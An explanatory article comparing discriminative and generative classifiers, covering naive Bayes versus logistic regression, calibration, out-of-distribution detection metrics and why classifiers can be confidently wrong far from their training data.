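# Discriminative and generative classifiers, and why a classifier can be confidently wrong far from its training data

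## What discriminative and generative classifiers model

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or ordinary mail, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers learn to do this from a training set of inputs that people have labeled correctly. There are two broad kinds of classifier. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x, but not p(x), which describes how common each input is. A generative classifier learns the joint distribution p(x,y), which determines both.

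Either kind of classifier can sort email, but the difference between them matters most for inputs unlike the training data. A classifier that has only learned to separate spam from ordinary mail may assign a corrupted file, or a message in a language it wasn't trained on, to one of the two classes with near certainty. Researchers disagree about whether this overconfidence comes from learning p(y|x) alone, and about whether modelling the inputs prevents it.

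### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

Suppose someone labels 100 emails from each of two mailboxes as spam or ordinary and notes which of them contain a certain word.

| | First mailbox: spam | First mailbox: ordinary | Second mailbox: spam | Second mailbox: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Word absent | 20 | 40 | 32 | 64 |

The joint probability of two things is the share of cases in which both hold. In the first mailbox, 30 of the 100 emails contain the word and are spam, so p(present, spam) = 0.30. A marginal probability ignores one of the two. The word appears in 30 + 10 = 40 emails, so p(present) = 0.40, and 50 emails are spam, so p(spam) = 0.50. A conditional probability counts only the cases that meet some condition. Of the 40 emails with the word, 30 are spam, so p(spam|present) = 0.75. Of the 60 without it, 20 are spam, so p(spam|absent)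 = 1/3.

One identity ties these quantities together:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Dividing through by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels.

Here p(y) is the prior, p(x|y) is the likelihood, and p(y|x) is the posterior. In the first mailbox, 60% of the spam and 20% of the ordinary mail contain the word, so the rule gives (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75, the same answer as direct counting. When inputs vary continuously, as pixel brightness does, p(x) is a density instead of a share. In both cases, "input density" means how much probability a model puts near an input, summed over all labels.

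In the second mailbox, p(spam|present) is 3/4 and p(spam|absent) is 32/96, or 1/3. These are the same posteriors as in the first mailbox, but the word now appears in 4% of the emails instead of 40%. A joint distribution determines the posteriors, but many joint distributions share the same ones, because combining 3/4 and 1/3 with any value of p(present) from 0 to 1 gives a valid joint distribution. Someone who has only the two posteriors cannot tell which mailbox they came from, or that emails with the word are ten times rarer in the second mailbox than in the first.

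### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* gives the standard definitions. A generative classifier models the joint distribution p(x,y), computes p(y|x) by Bayes' rule and picks the most likely label. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly, or learns a map from inputs to labels without using probabilities. The dispute over confident errors concerns classifiers that output p(y|x), because a plain map gives no measure of confidence. The word "generative" refers to sampling, since the joint distribution lets one produce artificial data by drawing a class from p(y) and then an input from p(x|y). A discriminative model can't do this because it leaves out p(x), as MIT's *Discriminative vs Generative Classification* points out.

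Learning a full joint distribution by counting is impractical for all but tiny problems. In *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, Mitchell (2017) calculates that with two classes and n yes/no features, the likelihoods alone require estimating 2(2ⁿ − 1) numbers. For 30 features that is about 2.1 billion (the chapter prints "more than 3 billion", apparently a slip), and estimating each one takes several training examples. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, avoids this by assuming that the features are independent within each class. The likelihood of an input then becomes a product, p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|y) × … × p(xₙ|y), and 30 features require only 60 numbers. The assumption is usually false, since features such as the words in an email tend to occur together.

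Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, train a naive Bayes classifier on five miniature film reviews, three negative and two positive, and then classify the phrase "predictable with no fun". The priors are 3/5 for negative and 2/5 for positive. The likelihood of each word is its share of all the words in that class, with one added to every count so that a word missing from one class does not make the product zero. Multiplying each prior by the word likelihoods gives 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the classifier labels the phrase negative, with a posterior of about 0.65.

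The two products in that calculation add up to p(x), about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the classification rule never uses this sum because p(x) is the same for every class, so dividing by it cannot change which class scores highest. A generative classifier therefore contains an input density, but it has to be computed separately because the posterior alone does not contain it. The word "with" appears in none of the five training reviews, and the standard procedure is to delete such words before computing anything, so even a generative classifier can discard the clearest evidence that an input is new.

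Logistic regression is the discriminative counterpart. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant b (the bias) to get a score z = w·x + b. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe a film review by six features, including its counts of positive words (3, with weight 2.5) and negative words (2, with weight −5.0). The review's score is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a 0.70 probability that the review is positive.

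Logistic regression with a single feature, the presence of the word, has the same best fit for both mailboxes, b = −0.69 and w = 1.79. The trained classifier therefore does not record that the word is common in one mailbox and rare in the other. Naive Bayes stores p(spam), p(present|spam) and p(present|ordinary), which are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20 for the first mailbox and 0.35, 0.086 and 0.015 for the second. Its posteriors agree with those of logistic regression, but one can also calculate from its three numbers the share of messages that contain the word, 40% in the first mailbox and 4% in the second.

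Ng and Jordan call naive Bayes and logistic regression a generative-discriminative pair: the same family of models, fitted to different targets. Mitchell proves the link for continuous features. Suppose that within each class every feature xᵢ follows a bell curve, with mean μᵢ₁ in class 1 and μᵢ₀ in class 0 and the same variance σᵢ² in both. Bayes' rule then gives p(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logarithm of p(x|1)p(1) / p(x|0)p(0). Each feature adds to z the amount

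[(xᵢ − μᵢ₀)² − (xᵢ − μᵢ₁)²] / 2σᵢ²

Expanding the squares cancels the xᵢ² terms and leaves a constant plus a weight (μᵢ₁ − μᵢ₀)/σᵢ² times xᵢ, which is the form of logistic regression. The cancelled term, which makes each bell curve fall off away from its mean, is still in the joint distribution but not in the posterior. Whether the generative or the discriminative classifier classifies better depends partly on how much training data there is.

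### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

With more than two classes, a discriminative classifier computes one score per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

softmax(zₖ) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, softmax converts the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 into the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 0.74. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all six would not change the probabilities. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these" unless its designers add a class for it.

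The last layer of a neural network classifier also applies softmax regression, but to a vector of learned features, called the representation, which the earlier layers compute from the input. Many networks build their layers from units that output max(0, t), which is t when t is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, called ReLU networks, the logits are a piecewise linear function of the input, so the graph of each logit is made of flat pieces joined at creases.

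Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(y|x), with y the correct label. If a review with a predicted probability of 0.70 for "positive" really is positive, the loss is 0.36; if it is negative, the loss is 1.2. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restate a standard result, the expected loss reaches its minimum if and only if the model's p(y|x) equals the true one. That expectation runs over inputs from the training distribution. A generative model instead maximises the joint log-likelihood, and the identity from the mailboxes splits that into two parts:

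log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Cross-entropy training keeps the left-hand part of the sum and drops log p(x).

### Deep generative models and "generative AI"

Naive Bayes is too crude for photographs, where neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other. Four families of neural network model such inputs:

- A variational autoencoder squeezes each input into a short code and reconstructs it, and its training maximises a lower bound on log p(x).
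- A normalizing flow converts simple random noise into data through a chain of invertible steps, which lets one compute p(x) exactly.
- An autoregressive model predicts each piece of an input (a pixel, a word) from the pieces before it, and the product of those predictions is p(x).
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted inputs a little at a time, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise; p(x) usually has to be bounded or approximated.

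Any of these becomes a generative classifier if one trains it to give p(x|y) for each class and combines the results with the class priors. Trained without labels, it gives only p(x), which is enough to flag unlikely inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes using flows and autoregressive models for this.

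"Generative AI" is a looser, commercial term for systems that produce text, images or sound. It overlaps only partly with "generative classifier". Both kinds of model can produce samples, but generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, do so without providing a value for p(x). Large language models can be discriminative or generative, depending on how they are used. Jurafsky and Martin note that predicting the next word is a classification with as many classes as the vocabulary has words, using a softmax over all of them. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of a whole text, so the same network is also an autoregressive generative model. A user who pastes in an email and asks whether it is spam gets something like p(y|x), which is discriminative use. To use the model as a generative classifier, one would compute the probability of the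 email's text after the word "spam" and after the word "ordinary", weight each by the prior for its class, and compare the results.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated when the confidence it outputs matches how often it is right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

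A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. Half the emails in the first mailbox are spam, so a program that gives every email a 0.5 chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish spam from other email. Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the distribution, since the definition averages over inputs and labels from a particular source. A classifier with a low ECE on one source can have a high ECE on another.

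A neural network's confidence does not always match its accuracy, even on inputs like its training data. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test cross-entropy got worse, so it classified more images correctly but its probabilities became less reliable. Temperature scaling, a simple fix that divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, helped on most datasets.

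That finding is still repeated as a general fact about neural networks, but it no longer holds for every design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported families of image classifiers that were both accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the newer designs ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, however, it made calibration worse, raising EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe of five corruption levels. These are only three designs, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026)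 still describes the remaining miscalibration as mostly overconfidence.

A language model's calibration depends on its stage of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that every base model it tested, meaning a model trained only to predict text, was well calibrated when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. The paper's explanation is that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it rises, whereas people who train image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue past that point. Later training on instructions and human feedback significantly degrades calibration, according to the literature reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

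### Out-of-distribution inputs and how to score a detector

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, adds that what counts as "the distribution" depends on the application. For example, a photograph of a known breed of dog in falling snow may or may not be OOD for a dog classifier, depending on the application.

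Covariate shift means that the inputs change in appearance but still belong to the known classes. Semantic shift means that an input belongs to a class the classifier was never trained on. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent. Its example of covariate shift is a vision system that works by day and then has to work at night, and its example of semantic shift is a system that is shown a bicycle when "bicycle" is not among its categories. A bicycle at night would involve both shifts. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines them formally. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), while semantic shift introduces labels that had probability zero in training. By that definition the two mailboxes differ only by a covariate shift, because their posteriors match, and a spam filter trained on the first would be perfectly calibrated on the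 second. This is impossible under semantic shift, because every label the classifier can give to an input from a new class is wrong.

Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. Some of it also tries to flag covariate shift, because accuracy tends to drop there. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" test with the opposite aim, in which a detector should accept known classes in altered form and reject only new ones. A detector that works as designed for one of these aims can therefore fail a test of the other.

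A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The score might be the classifier's confidence or the density a model assigns to the input. With either score, the detector rejects inputs that fall below the threshold.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input a higher strangeness score than a random in-distribution input, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, suppose four in-distribution inputs have strangeness scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.4 and 0.7. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

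FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. It can differ sharply from AUROC. For example, if a detector ranks 90% of in-distribution inputs below every OOD input and the other 10% above every OOD input, its AUROC is a respectable 0.90. But to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the threshold has to be above all the OOD inputs, so the detector accepts them all and its FPR95 is 100%.

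## The case for learning only the labels given the input

The simplest argument for discriminative classifiers is that a classifier only has to output labels, so learning anything more wastes data. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, made this a rule. As Ng and Jordan quote it, one should solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", such as modelling p(x|y). Cherkassky (2007) restates it as the "Keep-It-Direct Principle".

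### Why modelling the inputs is harder

In *Universal Learning Technology*, Vapnik gives two reasons for avoiding density estimation. A probability density over many features has many parameters. Estimating it is also an ill-posed problem because very different densities can fit the same finite sample about equally well, so each parameter takes a lot of data to estimate accurately. Predicting labels is easier. For example, if a straight line separates two classes, a wavy curve may put almost every input on the correct side even if it is a poor estimate of that line.

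In one example from Vapnik's article, solving an easier problem gave better predictions. The task was to predict which molecules would be biologically active, using 139,351 yes/no features and only 1,909 training examples. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, was 74.5% accurate when it learned a rule for all possible molecules and 82.3% accurate when it only had to label the 634 molecules in the test set.

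Taken strictly, this advice rules out estimating p(y|x) as well as using generative classifiers. Vapnik counts estimating p(y|x) as part of the over-ambitious classical approach, and a standard support vector machine outputs a label without a probability. Ng and Jordan apply the advice only to modelling p(x|y), so it still allows classifiers that learn p(y|x).

A wrong model of the inputs can also damage the posterior. In the first mailbox, 60% of the spam and 20% of the ordinary mail contained a certain word, and an email with the word had a 0.75 chance of being spam. Now add a second word that occurs in exactly the same emails. It carries no new information, but naive Bayes treats the two words as independent evidence and computes

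(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90

With five such words the answer rises to 0.996, so a generative classifier can be overconfident even on ordinary inputs. Logistic regression can divide its weight of 1.79 among the duplicates and still output 0.75, because training fits the posterior to the labels without any assumption about how the words occur together.

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Bishop and Lasserre (2007) drew 200 points from each of two classes, both horizontally stretched clouds, and labelled only two points per class. Their generative model assumed circular clouds. Fitting it to all 400 points produced a boundary at right angles to the correct one, because the fit depended mostly on covering the points and hardly at all on the four labels.

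### Efron's comparison when the input model is right

These examples assume that the input model is wrong. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron worked out how much worse discriminative training does when the input model is right. He compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class, with a different mean for each but the same covariance (the spread of the features and how they vary together). The data came from two such bell curves.

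Both methods then approach the best possible boundary as the training set grows, and the excess error of each shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Efron's measure, the asymptotic relative efficiency, is the excess error of discriminant analysis divided by that of logistic regression, in the limit of large samples. An efficiency of 0.5 means logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reprint Efron's figures for two equally common classes. The last column below is the reciprocal of the efficiency.

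| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

The loss is trivial when the classes overlap heavily and large when they are far apart. Logistic regression learns mostly from points near the boundary, and well-separated classes have few such points. Discriminant analysis, by contrast, uses every point to estimate the means and the covariance.

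Lee and Wang extended the comparison to methods that don't estimate probabilities. At a distance of 3, the support vector machine had an efficiency of 0.541, lower than logistic regression's 0.641, though a variant with a smoother loss reached 0.678. Learning the labels more directly is therefore not always more efficient, and when the correct form of the input distribution is known, a method that ignores it needs more data than one that uses it.

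### Ng and Jordan's two regimes

In practice nobody knows the correct form of the generative model. Ng and Jordan asked what happens when the assumed form may be wrong, and how the answer depends on the amount of training data. They compared naive Bayes with logistic regression because these two linear classifiers differ only in how their weights are chosen.

"On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers" first shows that, with unlimited training data, the discriminative classifier's error is never higher than that of its generative counterpart, naive Bayes. This is because discriminative training converges to the linear classifier with the fewest errors, and naive Bayes also converges to a linear classifier, which can't be better than the best one.

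Their other results concern how much data each method needs to get close to its own limit. For logistic regression with n features, a number of examples proportional to n is enough, and in the worst case necessary. This follows from Vapnik's theory, in which the data requirement grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of features.

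Naive Bayes can manage with a number of examples proportional to log n. The argument has two steps:

1. Each likelihood in naive Bayes is a simple proportion, such as the share of spam that contains a word. If a class has m training examples, the chance that one such estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). Two classes and n features give 2n likelihoods, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 4n·e^(−2ε²m). To keep this below 5% with ε = 0.05, about 1,800 examples per class are enough for 100 features, and about 2,700 for 10,000 features.
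2. Accurate likelihoods do not guarantee accurate labels, because the classifier adds up n log-ratios, one per feature, and the small errors add up too. But if a fixed share of the features carry information about the class, the typical total also grows in proportion to n. The accumulated error then changes the label only for inputs whose total is close to zero, and the theorem requires such inputs to be rare.

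With a hundred times as many features, naive Bayes therefore needs only about 50% more examples, while the bound for logistic regression rises a hundredfold. This weakens part of Vapnik's argument, because a model of the inputs can have many parameters and still need few examples if each parameter can be estimated separately. The result for naive Bayes assumes that neither class is very rare, that no feature is almost constant within a class, and that inputs are not concentrated near the boundary. Ng and Jordan show that the last condition holds for large n if the features are independent within each class and enough of them are informative. They call that independence unrealistic and offer weaker conditions that can also suffice.

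Together the results predict that naive Bayes should do better with little data, because its error is already near its limit, and that logistic regression should overtake it with more data, because its error has a lower limit. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets, 8 with continuous features and 7 with discrete ones, from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small classification problems. For each training size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They judged that the predictions held "surprisingly well", apart from a few cases, mainly small datasets, in which logistic regression never caught up.

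This result differs from Efron's for two reasons. Efron's generative classifier estimated a full covariance matrix, which can't be inverted with fewer than about n examples, so it could not have improved as quickly as naive Bayes does at first. Efron also assumed that the generative model was true, in which case there is no reason for logistic regression to become more accurate with enough data.

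### How far the two regimes extend

Xue and Titterington (2008) reran the 15 datasets in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and were less convinced. They counted the "few" original exceptions as 2 of the 8 continuous datasets and 4 of the 7 discrete ones. In their own runs, the two regimes appeared in only 3 of the 7 discrete datasets. They appeared in all 8 continuous datasets when the generative classifier treated features as independent, and in 6 when it estimated a full covariance matrix.

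They then simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data matched the generative model's assumptions, the generative classifier was best at every training size they tried, so logistic regression never overtook it. When the data badly violated the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and they found no convincing sign that the generative classifier learned faster at the start.

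Xue and Titterington also object to the pairing. Only naive Bayes assumes independent features, so the comparison partly measures how much that assumption hurts performance. Discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix is also a linear generative classifier, but it does not make that assumption. They conclude that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(y|x) or of p(x,y).

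The objection to the pairing is sound, but the counts are weaker evidence. Xue and Titterington plotted only training sets with more examples than features, because their version of logistic regression needed that many. Their plots therefore leave out part of the range in which naive Bayes should do better than logistic regression.

Another gap in Ng and Jordan's original proof was that it analysed a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of errors, whereas real software minimises the cross-entropy loss. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) closed this gap and extended the result from two classes to any fixed number. The contrast between log n and n still holds, with the added condition that some linear classifier comes close to the lowest achievable cross-entropy.

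They argue that this condition is plausible for the representations that large networks compute. They tested naive Bayes and logistic regression on representations from seven pretrained image networks, using CIFAR-100 and the 10-class CIFAR-10. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster with every network on both datasets. A classifier that approaches its limit faster can still have the higher error, however, and the two regimes appeared in only about half of the 14 combinations of network and dataset, mostly with networks pretrained with labels or captions.

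### Text classifiers in the transformer era

All of these classifiers are linear. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, ran the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used nine text datasets, including news topics, film reviews and hate speech, with seven training sizes from 128 examples up to the full dataset. They trained five kinds of classifier in three sizes (1, 6 and 12 layers) and repeated each run with three random seeds, for 2,835 runs in total:

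- An encoder converts the text into a representation and applies softmax to it. This is the discriminative classifier.
- A label-first autoregressive model reads a candidate label and then predicts the text word by word, which gives p(x|y). It needs one pass for each candidate label.
- A label-last autoregressive model reads the text and then predicts the label, so it needs only one pass.
- A masked model learns to fill in words hidden at random, and classifies by filling in the blank after "The label is". It does not give a true p(x,y), only an approximation built from the probability of each word given all the others.
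- A diffusion model learns to restore text in which more and more words have been hidden, and classifies by restoring a hidden label.

Every model started from random weights, which separates the effect of the training method from that of pretraining. Accuracy, which they measured by weighted F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms in each class), depended on model size as well as on data:

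- With 1 layer, every method was close to guessing on small training sets, and only the encoder kept improving with more data. There were no two regimes.
- With 6 layers, the diffusion model was best on small training sets on all nine datasets, and the encoder overtook it as the data grew, much as Ng and Jordan's theory would suggest.
- With 12 layers, the label-first autoregressive model and the diffusion model beat the encoder on small training sets. On large ones the masked model did best on all nine datasets.

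The 12-layer result is hard to reconcile with the view that a classifier should learn only the labels. A model that also learned to predict the words did better than the encoder, even with plenty of labelled data, which should favour the encoder. Kasa and colleagues suggest that predicting words works like built-in pretraining and steers the network towards solutions that generalise. However, the comparison wasn't quite even, because they trained the masked models for 200 passes through the data and the encoders for 30.

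They also damaged the test texts by deleting random words or word fragments, or replacing them with other random ones. The table shows how much of a text they had to damage before the score of a classifier trained on all the data fell by 10%, averaged over the datasets. A higher number is better because it means the classifier tolerated more damage.

| | Encoder | Autoregressive, label first | Autoregressive, label last | Masked | Diffusion |
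|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 6 layers | 47.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Deletion, 12 layers | 51.1% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Replacement, 6 layers | 37.8% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Replacement, 12 layers | 32.2% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model came first in three of the four rows, and the encoder came first in the other. The label-first autoregressive model, the most conventional generative classifier of the five, did worse than the encoder in every row. Modelling the inputs was therefore not enough to make a classifier robust to noise. The diffusion model probably did well because it is trained to repair damaged text, as Kasa and colleagues point out.

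The 12-layer encoder was also well calibrated at every training size when classifying film-review sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. The masked model needed a lot of data to match it. Kasa and colleagues could not measure the diffusion model's calibration because their version output a label without a usable probability.

At 12 layers, the encoder also trained faster, taking 2 to 5 hours on the full datasets compared with 5 to 12 for the diffusion model. But these results cover only in-distribution texts and randomly damaged versions of them. Kasa and colleagues did not test distribution shift, where some generative image classifiers have held up better, and their results may not carry over to pretrained models.

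### Adding a separate input density

The comparisons so far treat the choice as one between learning p(y|x) and learning p(x,y). Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, showed that a discriminative classifier can be seen as half of a joint model. Take a model with two separate sets of parameters, θ for the posterior and θ′ for the input density:

q(x,y) = p(y|x,θ) p(x|θ′)

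This is a proper joint distribution, so one can fit it in the usual generative way, by maximising the joint log-likelihood of the training data:

Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ) + Σ log p(xᵢ|θ′)

The left-hand sum contains only θ and the right-hand sum only θ′. Changing θ′ cannot affect the best value of θ, so each sum can be maximised on its own. Maximising the left-hand sum is the same as minimising cross-entropy. Fitting the joint model therefore gives exactly the discriminative classifier, plus an input density. (If one starts with prior beliefs about the parameters, those for θ and θ′ must be independent as well.)

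The first mailbox shows this in miniature. Let a be p(spam|present), b be p(spam|absent) and c be p(present). The joint log-likelihood of the 100 emails is

30 log a + 10 log(1 − a) + 20 log b + 40 log(1 − b) + 40 log c + 60 log(1 − c)

Its maximum is at a = 30/40, b = 20/60 and c = 40/100. If 900 unlabelled emails now arrive, none containing the word, c falls to 40/1,000, or 0.04. This changes the estimated input density but not the spam posteriors, a and b.

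A conventional generative classifier is the special case in which θ and θ′ must be equal. Minka uses this to explain why discriminative training can work better. It drops the constraint, which makes the model more flexible but also increases uncertainty about its parameters. Bishop and Lasserre add that the extra flexibility can help only if the generative model is wrong. If the model described the data perfectly, dropping the constraint would make the results worse, a loss that Efron had measured.

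When θ and θ′ are separate, unlabelled inputs improve only θ′, so they can't help the classifier. Bishop and Lasserre tried pulling θ and θ′ towards each other without forcing them to be equal. On the stretched clouds, where almost all the points were unlabelled, intermediate settings gave better classification than either keeping the two separate or making them equal.

Minka's result means that we can add any input density p(x) to a discriminative classifier without changing its predictions. Suppose a corrupted file reaches the spam filter, and the posterior for spam is 0.99 while p(x) is close to zero. The low density does not pull the posterior back towards 0.5, so adding p(x) offers protection only if the system also checks it before acting on the label.

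Defenders of discriminative learning therefore treat recognising strange inputs as a task for a separate component. The classifier picks the known label that fits best, and the other component checks whether choosing among those labels makes sense for this input. Minka's result guarantees that adding this component need not harm the classifier, but not that the component will work. Vapnik's advice applies to the component's design too, because rejecting strange inputs requires only a boundary around the familiar ones, which is easier to learn than the density at every point.

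## The case that this leaves a classifier without a sense of unfamiliarity

Critics of discriminative classifiers see the need for a separate component as a defect. They argue that a classifier trained only to separate known classes cannot tell a strange input from a familiar one. Smyth (1993) made this point about neural networks that monitor spacecraft-tracking antennas, writing in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that discriminative models have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting data that differ from their training data.

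### Confidence and density in a simple example

Suppose that each input is a single number, x, and that two classes are equally common. Within each class, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The left-hand class has a mean of −1 and the right-hand class has a mean of +1. Mitchell's formula for bell curves of equal variance then gives a score of

z = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

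so the posterior for the right-hand class is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). The input density p(x) is the average of the two curves.

| x | Posterior for the right-hand class | Input density p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An input of 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, and the chance of drawing one at least that large is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. Yet the classifier is more confident about it than about any ordinary input, and it is least confident at x = 0, where the density is highest. If OOD inputs all fell near 10, a detector that treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity would rank almost every in-distribution input as less familiar than the OOD inputs. Its AUROC would be close to 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

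The posterior at 10 is reasonable if the input came from one of the two classes, because that class would almost certainly be the right-hand one. It is misleading only when the input comes from somewhere else, such as a broken sensor, a possibility that p(y|x) does not account for.

### The argument step by step

Training constrains p(y|x) only where there are data. The expected cross-entropy weights each region of inputs by its probability. In the example, lowering the classifier's confidence to 0.5 for every x above 10 would raise the expected loss by only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Even a billion training examples would almost certainly include none from that region, so the training loss would be the same either way. Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, offer this as a simple explanation of overconfidence, saying that the loss leaves p(y|x) "unregulated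 and unstable" wherever p(x) is close to zero. But this allows low confidence as easily as high, so the argument needs further steps.

The outputs must also sum to one over the known classes. A two-class classifier's least confident output is 0.5 for each class, but that is also the right output for a familiar input on the boundary, such as x = 0. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, therefore distinguish uncertainty about which known label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input is OOD. They tested scores based on label uncertainty on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, so more than one label may be correct. The scores barely separated these familiar photographs from photographs of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

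In practice the known classes rarely cover every case. Smyth points out that a large antenna has thousands of possible faults. Each is very unlikely, but there is a significant chance that at least one will occur, and giving every minor fault its own class isn't practical.

Scores can also grow with distance from the boundary, as w·x + b does in logistic regression. Researchers have since proved a similar result for ReLU networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, illustrate this with a line that separates circles from squares. A point far out on the circles' side gets a confident label of "circle" even if it is nowhere near the circles. They acknowledge that this picture does not automatically carry over to deep networks and images.

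Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, add that when inputs have many dimensions, the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the region that class's training examples occupy. An artificial image can then be deep inside the assigned region but far from every real example.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, have described the difficulty in similar terms. Turner's post *Open-Category Classification* says that a two-class classifier divides the input space into two volumes that are "far too expansive". It quotes an example in which a learner is given five burritos. The learner should find a category that covers as little space as possible while leaving enough room for a new burrito that differs slightly from the five, rather than the simplest rule that separates burritos from other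 things. Turner hoped that solving a more general version of this problem would lead to AI agents that reliably ask for clarification when they should.

Finally, a network need not learn features that don't help separate the known classes. Suppose inputs in the example have a second feature, u, which has the same normal distribution in both classes, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best logistic regression gives u a weight of zero, so an input with x = 1 and u = 50 gets the same posterior, 0.88, as one with x = 1 and u = 0. Naive Bayes also gives 0.88, because the likelihood of u is the same for both classes and cancels out. But naive Bayes also models the density of the inputs, which is lower at u = 50 than at u = 0 by a factor of about 10⁵⁴³.

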